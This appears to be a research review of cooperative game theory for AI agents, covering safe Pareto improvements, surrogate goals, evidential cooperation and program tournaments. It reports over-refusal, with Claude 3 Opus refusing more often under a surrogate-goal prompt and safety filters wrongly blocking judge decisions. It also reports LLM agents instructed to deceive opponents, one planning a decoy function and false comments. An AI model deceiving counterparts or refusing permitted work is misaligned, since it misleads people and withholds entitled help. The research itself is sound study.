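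The countries can avoid war by changing their commissions' instructions. Each tells its commission not to raise an army and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as worth −3, although such a clash is really worth 1 to each country. Each country's instructions apply only if the other gives the same ones, since otherwise one country could keep its army and take the desert.

The commissions now face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices about whether to demand the desert. Whenever they would have gone to war, each country gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, both countries get what they would have got anyway.

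This argument assumes that the commissions ignore any option that is worse than some other option no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The countries do not need to know how likely war is or agree on who should get the desert.

How much they gain does depend on what the commissions would have done. If the commissions would have played the game's symmetric equilibrium, in which each demands the desert a quarter of the time and war breaks out in one game out of 16, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If both commissions would always have demanded the desert, the instructions raise it from −3 to 1.

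### Promises that others can check

In the Demand Game, each country has to trust that the other's commission treats a harmless clash as a disaster. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises whose violation would be visible from how the game is played.

The simplest kind of promise is disarmament, in which a player promises not to take certain actions. Players who can credibly reveal how they would have played by default can also promise to respond to that information in a particular way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found efficient methods for deciding whether some kinds of promise can produce an improvement, but proved that the problem is computationally hard for other kinds.

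They also study token games, in which the players announce moves that have no effect in themselves. The players promise beforehand what they will really do after each combination of announcements. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add payments between the players and give an example based on Chicken. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would normally never concede, because swerving is always better for them.

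| Announcements | Payoffs if the players really did this | Payoffs under their promises |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player announces "dare", the second concedes and the first pays them 3, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both announce "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each.

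Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. The promises leave some risk of a crash because removing that risk alone would make daring more attractive.

The players can avoid crashing if an outsider is willing to bet on the game. Without the option to concede, their payoffs add up to −18 in a crash and 6 otherwise. The players sell the outsider a contract that pays 24 if both announce "dare". They then always choose a safe outcome, and pay the 24 if both announced "dare". In that case they lose as much as in a crash, but the money goes to the outsider instead of being destroyed.

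If each player dares one time in six, as in the mixed equilibrium, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Selling it at that price raises the players' combined average payoff from 5.33 to 6. The buyer must have no influence on the game, and the players should not learn the price before they play, because knowing it could change their beliefs about each other.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments in token games made improvements much more common. But payments also gave the players another way to compete over the gains, which tended to make it harder for them to agree on a particular improvement.

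### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a partial solution to this selection problem for programs that can read each other's code. Each player starts with a default program, which can bargain in any way at all, and puts it inside a program that can renegotiate. The new program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
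2. It works out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome is inefficient, it lists the improvements it would accept. The list can depend on the other side's program.
4. If the two lists overlap, both programs carry out an efficient choice from the overlap. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

In the scheduling example, each AI assistant insists on its own person's favourite slot, so both people get nothing. Renegotiation could move the meeting to the third slot, which is worth 1 to each person. The assistants would still have made their original demands.

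Under certain assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side gets at least its worst payoff among all the efficient outcomes, so neither ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded. In the scheduling game, conceding means accepting the other person's favourite slot, so each person gets at least 1. In the game of Chicken from the previous section, each driver would get at least −1 after a clash, instead of −100. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight also gets −1.

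Even an aggressive bargainer has a reason to accept this minimum. The outcomes it must add to its list give the other side at most what it would have got by conceding, so the other side gains nothing by causing a clash instead of giving in. The aggressive bargainer can also list its own favourite outcome, and will sometimes get it.

The players may get no more than this minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly. Tossing a coin to choose between the two favourite slots would give each player an average of 2, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree to do so.

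The theorem also assumes that both players know all the payoffs, submit their programs at the same time and can read each other's code exactly. Each must be certain that the other will not punish a willingness to renegotiate, for example by becoming more aggressive or by shortening its own list because the other's list has grown. Finally, the theorem assumes that players add the required outcomes even when they are indifferent, since adding them might not change a player's expected payoff.

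### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported an experiment on whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 generated and the researchers corrected. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner that it will spread damaging rumours unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

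Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend the money on pineapple pizzas, to check that the model did not start giving in to every threat. Another 1,216 scenarios involved burning money without any threat. The surrogate goal should make no difference in these, because Bob does not want his agent to waste resources on preventing other people's money from being burned.

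The researchers compared a simple prompt, fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a method that splits the task into three steps, each with its own prompt. In the three-step method, the model first detects whether there is a surrogate threat, then translates it into the ordinary threat. Finally, it responds to the translation, using a prompt that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

| Method | How closely responses to surrogate threats matched responses to ordinary ones | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
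|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the other methods | Just over 5 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning, more than 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9 percentage points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |

A fourth method, which added fine-tuning to the translation step, also did better than the simple prompt. Fine-tuning a model on its own responses worked better than fine-tuning it on responses from GPT-4, a more capable model.

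The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on tests of general ability, mainly because the model refused to answer more often, but GPT-4's scores did not fall. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers had to adjust the original prompts because some models never gave in to threats, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones.

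The threats were fixed pieces of text, so the experiment tested only the target's side of the bargain. It could not show whether a real opponent would trust the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

### Reasons the parties might not use these methods

Oesterheld has identified a gap in the theoretical justification for safe Pareto improvements. The argument about the Demand Game shows that the new instructions are better than letting the commissions play the original game as they see fit. But Aliceland might expect to do better than either by ordering its commission to demand the desert. Renegotiation programs are meant to close this gap, because any program can serve as the default, including one that always makes the same demand.

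The parties may also demand more if failure becomes less harmful, as with the descending schedules of offers. Suppose both drivers in the earlier game of Chicken know that renegotiation will replace every crash with a payoff of −1 each. You then get −1 if the other driver commits, whether you commit or wait. If the other driver waits, you get 5 by committing and 2 by waiting. Both drivers therefore have reason to commit, and both get −1. Without this protection, they might have tossed a coin and averaged 2.

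A party might therefore agree to renegotiate only if doing so does not raise the other side's demands. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk are considering two versions of this condition. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. Foreknowledge independence requires that the agent's demand not depend on whether it expected the other side to take part.

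A program that always demands 80% satisfies the first condition. It fails the second if its designer would have chosen 60% without the prospect of renegotiation. The second condition is harder to check, because it concerns what the designer would have done with different expectations.

For the same reason, surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. If Bob's agent adopts its surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, it will care about the threats its demands might provoke. But if Bob sets the demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later protect him, he has less reason to moderate them.

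It may also matter which party commits first. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open what happens when one side chooses its program before the other. If the first side offers to renegotiate, it might reveal private information, for example that it is especially afraid of conflict.

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk expect advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worry that the systems or their developers could rule out these improvements by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems left no humans to give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal even to limit further damage. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to look for simple warning signs that developers could check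 for.

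## Compromise between agents that never meet

Renegotiation requires programs that can read each other, and a surrogate goal helps only if the other side can tell that it is real. Some agents cannot observe each other at all, such as civilizations so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Oesterheld (2017) argued in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that even these agents can cooperate. A large enough universe probably contains many agents who reason much as you do but have different goals. If you care about what happens where they live, you have a reason to promote their goals, because your doing so is evidence that they are promoting yours. Researchers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

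Two FairBots cooperate because each finds a proof about the other's code. In ECL, the agents are linked only by the similarity of their reasoning, an idea the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. They cannot read each other's code or check afterwards who helped. LessWrong's article on acausal trade describes Hofstadter's example of 20 players who cannot communicate. Each may ask for a billion dollars, but a player gets the money only if nobody else asks. Players who expect the others to reason exactly as they do should each ask with a probability of one in 20, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins.

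In acausal trade, agents do each other favours because each can predict, perhaps by simulation, whether the other will do its part. The agents need not be alike. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats ECL as the special case where similarity replaces simulation, but doubts that there is a sharp line between them. To work out what a similar agent would do if you chose differently, you have to reason about an agent that is trying to work out the same thing about you.

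### Equilibria in which the choices are linked

A Nash equilibrium cannot represent this kind of cooperation, because it compares a player's options while holding the other player's strategy fixed. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, defines an alternative for players whose acts may be correlated. Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the first player does *a* and the second does *b*, and let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the first player's payoff. The first player's expected payoff from doing *a* is

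Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *b*), summed over every act *b*,

where *p*(*b* | *a*) is the probability of *b* given *a*. The distribution *p* is a dependency equilibrium if, for both players, every act with a positive probability has at least as high an expected payoff as any other act.

This formula is undefined for an act that a player never performs. Spohn therefore compares the payoffs in the limit of a sequence of distributions that approach *p* and give every act a positive probability.

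The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 to a lone defector. Suppose both players believe there is a small probability ε that they both defect, and that otherwise they both cooperate. Each player then expects 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. This holds however small ε is, so mutual cooperation with probability 1 is a dependency equilibrium.

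Every Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, is also a dependency equilibrium. Other dependency equilibria lie between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. For example, if both agents cooperate 37.5% of the time, both defect 37.5% of the time, and each is the lone defector 12.5% of the time, then each agent's expected payoff is 1.5 whether it cooperates or defects.

Spohn had the idea long before publishing it, but put it aside because it seemed to make little sense. It seemed to require the players' acts to cause each other. Spohn later concluded that a common cause could link their decisions instead. Distant civilizations may have no shared past to supply such a cause, so Treutlein suggests that the similarity of their decision procedures could play this role.

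Spohn also proved that a combination of definite acts is a dependency equilibrium whenever it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. In the proof, each player believes that if it does its part, the other will almost certainly do the same, and that otherwise the other will revert to the Nash equilibrium. Treutlein extends the result to many players who are uncertain about each other's goals. Such beliefs would support cooperation, but the theorem gives the players no reason to hold them. If the players' acts are independent, the only dependency equilibria are Nash equilibria.

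### Gains from trade at a distance

LessWrong's article describes two agents, one that mainly needs time and another that mainly needs space. Each may be in a place where the other's resource is plentiful. Suppose each can produce either 1 unit of what it values or 3 units of what the other values. Both get 1 if they work for themselves and 3 if they work for each other. If only one helps, it gets nothing and the other gets 4.

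This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Let *h* be the probability that the other agent helps if you help, and *k* the probability that it helps if you don't. Helping is worth 3*h* and not helping is worth 1 + 3*k*, so an evidential agent helps if *h* exceeds *k* by more than 1/3.

Treutlein works through a less symmetrical case. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on their own goals or the other's. Alice gains 1 for every unit either of them spends on her. Bob's returns diminish, and *x* units spent on him in one place give him √(2*x*).

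| | Alice spends on Bob | Bob spends on himself | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pursues only their own goals | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.85 | 1.85 | 11.30 | 3.85 |

They both gain because Bob's fifth unit adds only 0.33 to his own total, whereas the first unit Alice spent on him would add 1.41. With more agents, one can help a second, who helps a third, who helps the first.

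### Which compromise to aim for

Many other compromises would also benefit both. Along the Pareto boundary, Bob's payoff falls from 4.47 to 3.16 as Alice's rises from 10 to 12.5. All of these are dependency equilibria, and Alice and Bob cannot discuss which to choose.

Treutlein proves that, when the boundary is smooth and the agents' contributions add up, the outcome is efficient only if everyone maximises the same weighted sum of utilities. At the Nash solution, Alice and Bob both count one unit of Bob's utility as worth about 1.92 units of Alice's. Settling on the weights is difficult. Oesterheld had suggested rescaling everyone's utilities to have equal variance across the possible outcomes and then adding them up. In Treutlein's counterexample, two agents get 0 each by pursuing their own goals, but the rescaled sum is higher for an outcome that gives one of them −1 and the other 3, so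 the agent that would lose has no reason to take part.

Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because they expect others to choose it too. It is simple, models of ordinary bargaining lead to it, and it follows from several sets of plausible axioms. One of these axioms requires that if some agents' payoffs are fixed and the rest renegotiate, those renegotiating reach the same result as before. For these reasons, other civilizations might discover the Nash solution early, as economists on Earth did.

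The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives everyone the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, seems less suitable to Treutlein. If three agents can share a surplus of 1 and two of them have the same goal, Kalai–Smorodinsky gives that goal half of the surplus, as though only one agent held it, while the Nash solution gives it two-thirds. Treutlein also rejects a solution of Armstrong's because it can leave a participant worse off.

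However, some agents may do better by leaving a Nash compromise. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents would get 3 each on their own. The Nash solution gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. The third agent gains a lot from the compromise but contributes little to it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same weakness in this example.

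The Nash solution also needs a disagreement outcome, even though the agents never negotiate. The obvious choice, in which everyone pursues their own goals, doesn't account for compromises among only some of the agents. In another example, it gives three agents 5, 5 and 15, but the first two could get 8 each through a compromise that leaves the third with 5. No outcome gives the third agent at least 15 and the others at least 8. Treutlein suggests measuring each agent's gains relative to what it could secure if the others, without making threats, formed the compromises that were worst for it.

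Agents may still aim for different compromises. Suppose Alice spends only 1.25 on Bob, as in the efficient compromise she likes best, and Bob spends 2.5 on himself, as in the one he likes best. She gets 11.25 and he gets 3.82, almost as much as under the Nash solution. Their contributions add up even when their aims differ, so a mismatch doesn't cause a crash, as it can in Chicken.

A mismatch can do more harm when resources convert one for one between two agents' goals. Many pairs of contributions then give each agent the same fair total of 1. In Treutlein's example, the first agent contributes 2 to its own goal and −1 to the second's, while the second contributes 0.5 to each goal, so the first ends up with 2.5 and the second with −0.5. Treutlein expects such cases to be rare, but leaves open how much agents would typically lose by choosing different solutions.

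### Uncertainty about who is out there

Alice and Bob know each other's goals, but Treutlein also considers two equally common kinds of agent with different goals, where each agent believes that any other agent shares its goals with probability *p*. The table, calculated from Treutlein's formulas, shows the gain from the Nash solution as a percentage of what agents would get by pursuing only their own goals. The last column assumes a billion units of resources.

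| Probability *p* that another agent shares your goals | Gain if utility is the square root of resources | Gain if utility is the logarithm of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| 99% | 0.005% | 0.7% |

With square roots, the gains fall quickly as *p* rises, because each agent expects fewer agents of the other kind to exist and the compromise also has each of them give less. Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease". With logarithms, even a small share of a large stock of resources is worth a lot, so the gains fall more slowly.

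The number of agents also affects whether compromise is worthwhile. In another of Treutlein's games, each agent can produce either 3 units of value for its own kind or 2 for each of the two equally common kinds. If everyone makes the same choice and there is one other agent, an agent can expect 2 + 2 = 4 for its kind from compromising and 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 from refusing. With ten others, it can expect 22 from compromising and 18 from refusing. An agent is certain to share its own goals, but each other agent has only a one-half chance of sharing them. That certainty makes compromise less attractive in a small group but hardly matters in a large one.

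Some agents will not reason as you do, and their choices don't depend on yours. If only a tenth of the agents with each goal reason like you, the expected losses and gains from compromise both shrink to a tenth, so compromise is still worthwhile in a large population. You gain less from it if agents who share your goal are more likely to reason like you. Suppose the two goals are equally common, but 90% of the agents who share yours reason like you, compared with 10% of the others. Among the agents whose choices are linked to yours, *p* is then 90% instead of 50%, and in the square-root case the gain from compromise drops from 41% to 0.6%.

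### Whether the correlation is strong enough

Your choice may be very weak evidence of what any particular stranger will do. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a 2024 collection of objections and replies, argues that small effects add up over many agents. Suppose a million agents share your goals and a million have different ones, and each can again produce 1 unit for its own side or 3 for the other. If your helping raises each agent's probability of helping by 0.1 percentage points, you can expect 1,000 more agents from the other side to help yours, which is worth 3,000 units. You can also expect 1,000 more agents on your side to give up 1 unit each. The net gain is 2,000 units, less the 1 you give up yourself.

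This reply assumes that the effects on different agents are at least partly independent. If there were instead a tiny chance of influencing everyone and otherwise no influence, the case for helping would depend on a very unlikely event.

A more serious objection is that your choice may be correlated more strongly with agents who share your goals than with the rest. If your helping raised the probability of helping by a full percentage point among those who share your goals, 10,000 of them would give up a unit each, and you would lose 7,000 units overall. With these payoffs, helping leaves you worse off once your choice affects that probability more than three times as much for agents who share your goals as for the rest. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, considers it plausible that agents are much more correlated with those who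 share their values. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* argues similarly that the agents who reason like you either share your values or have values you cannot predict, so trading with them is impossible or takes a lot of resources.

The correlation must also hold once you reason about it. A reader of the 2024 collection pointed out that your decision to practise ECL may be what distinguishes you from an otherwise similar agent that does not. Supporters reply that the relevant choice is the more abstract one of whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone who makes the same commitment. They argue that many kinds of agent could consider this commitment and would be in much the same position when deciding whether to make it. Another reader found this plausible enough to count in favour of ECL, but was not convinced that the commitment is so natural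 or the agents so alike.

### Why a causal agent stays out

A causal decision theorist can accept all the correlations and still refuse to help, because helping requires a sacrifice here and changes nothing elsewhere. Spohn hopes to justify cooperation causally by treating the players' decisions as effects of a common cause, but also allows that a player is free to break the link and defect. If defecting leaves the other player's act unchanged, a causal agent will defect and get 3 instead of 2.

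Another reply appeals to doubt about which decision theory is right. In the example with a net gain of about 2,000, someone who gives evidential decision theory only a 1% chance of being right would weigh 1% of that gain, or about 20 units, against an almost certain loss of 1 unit. William MacAskill and colleagues call this argument the evidentialist's wager. It requires a common scale for comparing the stakes under the two theories. If DiGiovanni is right about the correlations, the wager also supports refusing to help, because evidential decision theory would then predict a large loss from helping. The 2024 collection rejects relying on the wager when someone is almost certain that causal decision theory is correct, but argues that such certainty is unjustified.

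Functional decision theory does not settle whether its agents should help distant strangers, because it has no clear formal account of the logical connection between merely similar agents.

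## Tournaments of programs and language models that read each other

Programmers can exchange exact copies of their programs, which lets them check how the others' programs reason. Civilizations that never meet have no such check. Several programmers have held tournaments in which the programs read or run each other. The theorems about FairBot show that such programs can cooperate, and the tournaments test whether people and language models write programs that cooperate.

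### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, a Less Wrong user called AlexMennen held a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs written in the language Scheme. Each program played every other entry once. It received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to cooperate or defect. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it scored as if it had cooperated, but its opponent scored as if the failed program had defected, so nobody could gain by making either program fail. The highest total score won half a bitcoin.

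There were 21 entries. According to *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, the three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random.

Their success was partly luck. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, because some of their opponents acted randomly. One reader ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores:

| Entry | How it played | Original score | Average over 100 reruns |
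|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Defected against all but three unconditional cooperators | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Defected against everyone | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random, half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Defected at random, half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.12 |

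The original top three fell to third, sixth and seventh, and two programs that almost always defected took the lead. Selbram had not intended one of them to defect so often. It was meant to copy the moves of opponents that simulated it properly and to defect against the rest, but Selbram had expected many more opponents to simulate it properly.

Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting. An opponent that simulated it twice therefore ran out of time and lost the one point that mutual defection would have earned. The delay lowered a rival's score without raising Quinn's own, which matters when only the winner gets a prize. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player has no reason to care how many points the other gets.

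Defection scored well because so many entries failed to punish it. Another reader found that all but two of the programs that cooperated with selbram's would also have cooperated with a program that always defected. One entrant submitted a program despite noticing that it cooperated with such a defector and defected against itself.

One reader suggested that people who wrote elaborate programs had prepared for other elaborate programs, while most of the entries were very simple. PrudentBot would have defected against the random programs, since their moves did not depend on what it did. The tournament is therefore better evidence of how hard elaborate programs are to write in a few weeks than of what they could achieve.

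### Simulation as a built-in function

*Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament* describes a successor with different rules. The programs were written in Haskell and could simulate their opponents but not read their code. Each match lasted 100 rounds. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a lone defector earned 5 while the cooperator earned nothing. After every program had played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out and the rest played again. The organiser repeated the whole tournament 1,000 times.

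A program learns less by simulating its opponent than by reading its source code. An opponent that defects once in ten million moves looks the same as one that always cooperates unless the program simulates it millions of times. CliqueBot is also impossible, because a program that can only simulate its opponent cannot compare the opponent's code with its own. When a reader pointed this out, the organiser agreed that "program equilibrium" was the wrong name for the tournament.

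Because the number of rounds was fixed, two programs could simulate each other without getting stuck in an endless loop. A program could simulate how its opponent would behave in a later round, and the simulated opponent might look ahead to a still later one, but this chain had to end by round 100.

Looking ahead also fixed a weakness in tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, so it cannot punish a defection in the last round. One entrant described a program that stops cooperating in round 98 if a simulation shows that its opponent would defect in round 99 or 100. An opponent planning a late defection would then get at most 3 points from the last three rounds, instead of the 9 from steady cooperation. Two copies of this program cooperate throughout, and neither player could do better by switching to another program.

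Eleven programs took part. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place, ahead of VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot. All three simulated their opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection. They cooperated if it would and usually defected if it would not. In 963 of the 1,000 runs, these three were the only finalists and cooperated with each other in every round. TatForTit won 32 runs by defecting near the end of its matches with DavidMonRoBot, and the other five runs ended in ties between CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot.

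These programs cooperated far more reliably than those of 2013, but much of the improvement may have come from playing repeated rounds. A player who can retaliate in the next round has less need to predict the opponent's move. SimHatingTitForTat, which ran no simulations, had the second-highest average score in the first stage. DavidMonRoBot's author thought that plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well against these opponents.

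### Language models that read and write programs

In the earlier tournaments, a program could use its opponent's code only in ways its author had planned for, whereas a language model can read unfamiliar code and write a reply to it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) begins by testing how well 12 models understood 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

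To make sure the models were not just recognising names such as "Tit For Tat", the researchers also replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

| Model | Correct on the original code | Correct with all names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 41.5% |

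The models made more mistakes on programs that acted randomly. Even the best of them misjudged about one program in eight.

The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair met ten times, and both agents wrote a new Python program for each meeting. Before writing, an agent could study its opponent's previous program and the results so far. It then described its strategy in words and turned the description into code. During play, the program could read the opponent's current code.

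The agents played two games, a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as in 2014 and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid that contains a red coin and a blue coin. A player earns 1 point for picking up either coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. A player cooperates by leaving the other player's coins alone.

The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score. They told others to do so as cooperatively as possible, while defending themselves if necessary, and told a third group that they could mislead their opponents. The researchers ran the whole experiment ten times for each pairing.

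All three kinds of agent generally scored best against the cooperative agents. The other two kinds made moderate gains by exploiting cooperative agents, but being allowed to deceive gave no substantial advantage. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers did best.

GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared each new program with the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents the most, and only they often wrote programs meant to mislead. These differences mainly confirm that the agents followed their instructions. Only 9.9% of the programs written after the first meeting showed no response to the opponent's earlier program.

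In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent worked out that its opponent always followed a fixed rule to head for a coin. It planned to predict the opponent's next step, choose the best reply, and hide this method behind a decoy function and false comments. The program it wrote predicted the opponent's next step but left out the decoy and the false comments, so an opponent that read the code could have seen what the program was doing.

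Over the ten meetings, the programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma became simpler as the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, while the programs for the Coin Game became more complex until near the end. In both games, the programs relied on reading the opponent's code more in the first meeting than in later ones. After the first meeting, the agents mostly studied their opponents between meetings and wrote programs that responded to past moves.

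Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds of agent would spread if successful ones became more common. In the Coin Game, score-maximisers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

In a separate experiment, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that would cooperate with similar programs, without letting the two authors coordinate. Over ten 20-round matches, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. CliqueBot would have defected because the two programs were not identical. But the researchers also suggested cooperating at first and using tit-for-tat as a fallback, so similarity may not explain the high rate.

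None of these experiments compared the agents with similar ones that could not see each other's code, so it is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code and how much from repeated play.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) independently developed a related method in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. A language model reads the other player's program, writes the best reply it can, and revises it using the resulting payoffs and automatic checks for errors. They report that this works in several coordination games and in a foraging task that requires cooperation.

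### Strategies written in ordinary language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) removes both the code and the repetition. Each player submits a short document explaining in English how it will treat others. When two players meet, one is the dictator and can either share 60 units equally or take them all. The recipient has no say. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. The players then swap roles.

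A player who receives *v* units gets a utility of ln(1 + *v*), so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing lowers the dictator's utility from ln 61 to ln 31, a loss of 0.68. It raises the recipient's from 0 to ln 31, a gain of 3.43. The exchange rate between a share received and a share given is therefore

ln 31 / (ln 61 − ln 31) ≈ 5.07.

A strategy can afford to share with five more players if this persuades one more player to share with it.

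The nine strategies in the tournament contained about 500 words in total. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 81 combinations, including each strategy against itself:

| Strategy | Shares with | Takes from | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Those who would share with it | Selfish | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators who are not too generous | All except itself, Mirror and Conditional cooperator | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
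| Chivalry | Those who would share with an unconditional cooperator | Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Those who reciprocate | Generous, Selfish | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Those who seem kind or cooperative | Selfish | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Those whose copies would share with each other | Selfish | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
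| Intelligence | Those whose choices depend on the recipient | Generous, Selfish | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | Nobody | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Nobody | Everyone | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

Mirror finished narrowly ahead of Cooperation coalition because receiving one more share raised its score by 3.43, while giving five more lowered it by 3.38.

The two unconditional strategies, Selfish and Generous, came last because they received fewer shares than strategies like Mirror. Selfish gave eight fewer shares than Mirror, which saved it 5.42, but it also received seven fewer, which lost it 24.04. Generous gave only one more share than Mirror, to Selfish, but received three fewer. Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator and Intelligence all exploited it, much as PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot.

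These results depend on players having diminishing returns. If utility were proportional to the units received, players would lose as much by giving a share as they gained by receiving one, so sharing would create no surplus. Glass kept the judge's decisions fixed while varying the value of a share, and found that conditional sharers prevailed whenever players gained clearly more from receiving a share than they lost by giving one.

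The results also depend on which strategies are present. For any strategy, someone could write another that recognises it and treats it badly, as TrollBot does to some programs. Glass warns that adding even one strategy to the nine could change which ones do best, and reports no tournament with a larger pool.

### When conditional cooperators punish each other

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both share with Mirror and take from Selfish, but they also take from each other. The coalition punishes unconditional cooperators because their generosity rewards exploiters, while Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from an unconditional cooperator. Their rules about whom to punish are incompatible, like those of Kokotajlo's two AI systems with different definitions of bullying. When they meet and play both roles, each gets 4.11 instead of the 6.87 it would get if both shared.

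If there are no selfish players, Generous does as well as Mirror, so unconditional sharers can spread and make exploitation profitable again. The coalition addresses this weakness by driving unconditional sharers out, while Chivalry protects them by withholding its share from anyone who exploits them. An exploiter gains 0.68 from each unconditional sharer but loses 3.43 from each player like Chivalry, so exploitation is profitable only if there are more than five unconditional sharers for every such player.

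Glass simulated populations in which the more successful strategies became more common, to see which rule would prevail. With strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixtures ended with equal numbers of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator. The other 20% ended with Mirror, Chivalry, Generous, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability. Almost everyone shared in both cases, so the two rules would have led to nearly the same total welfare. The group with Chivalry prevailed only if it clearly outnumbered the other at the start.

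### Other judges

Two other models judged the same 81 combinations. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. Claude's safety filters wrongly blocked eight of Fable's decisions involving Chivalry, so Claude Opus 4.8 made those. Opus 4.6's decision was the majority view in every case. The disagreements were all about borderline classifications, such as whether Anti-exploiter was generous enough for the coalition to punish.

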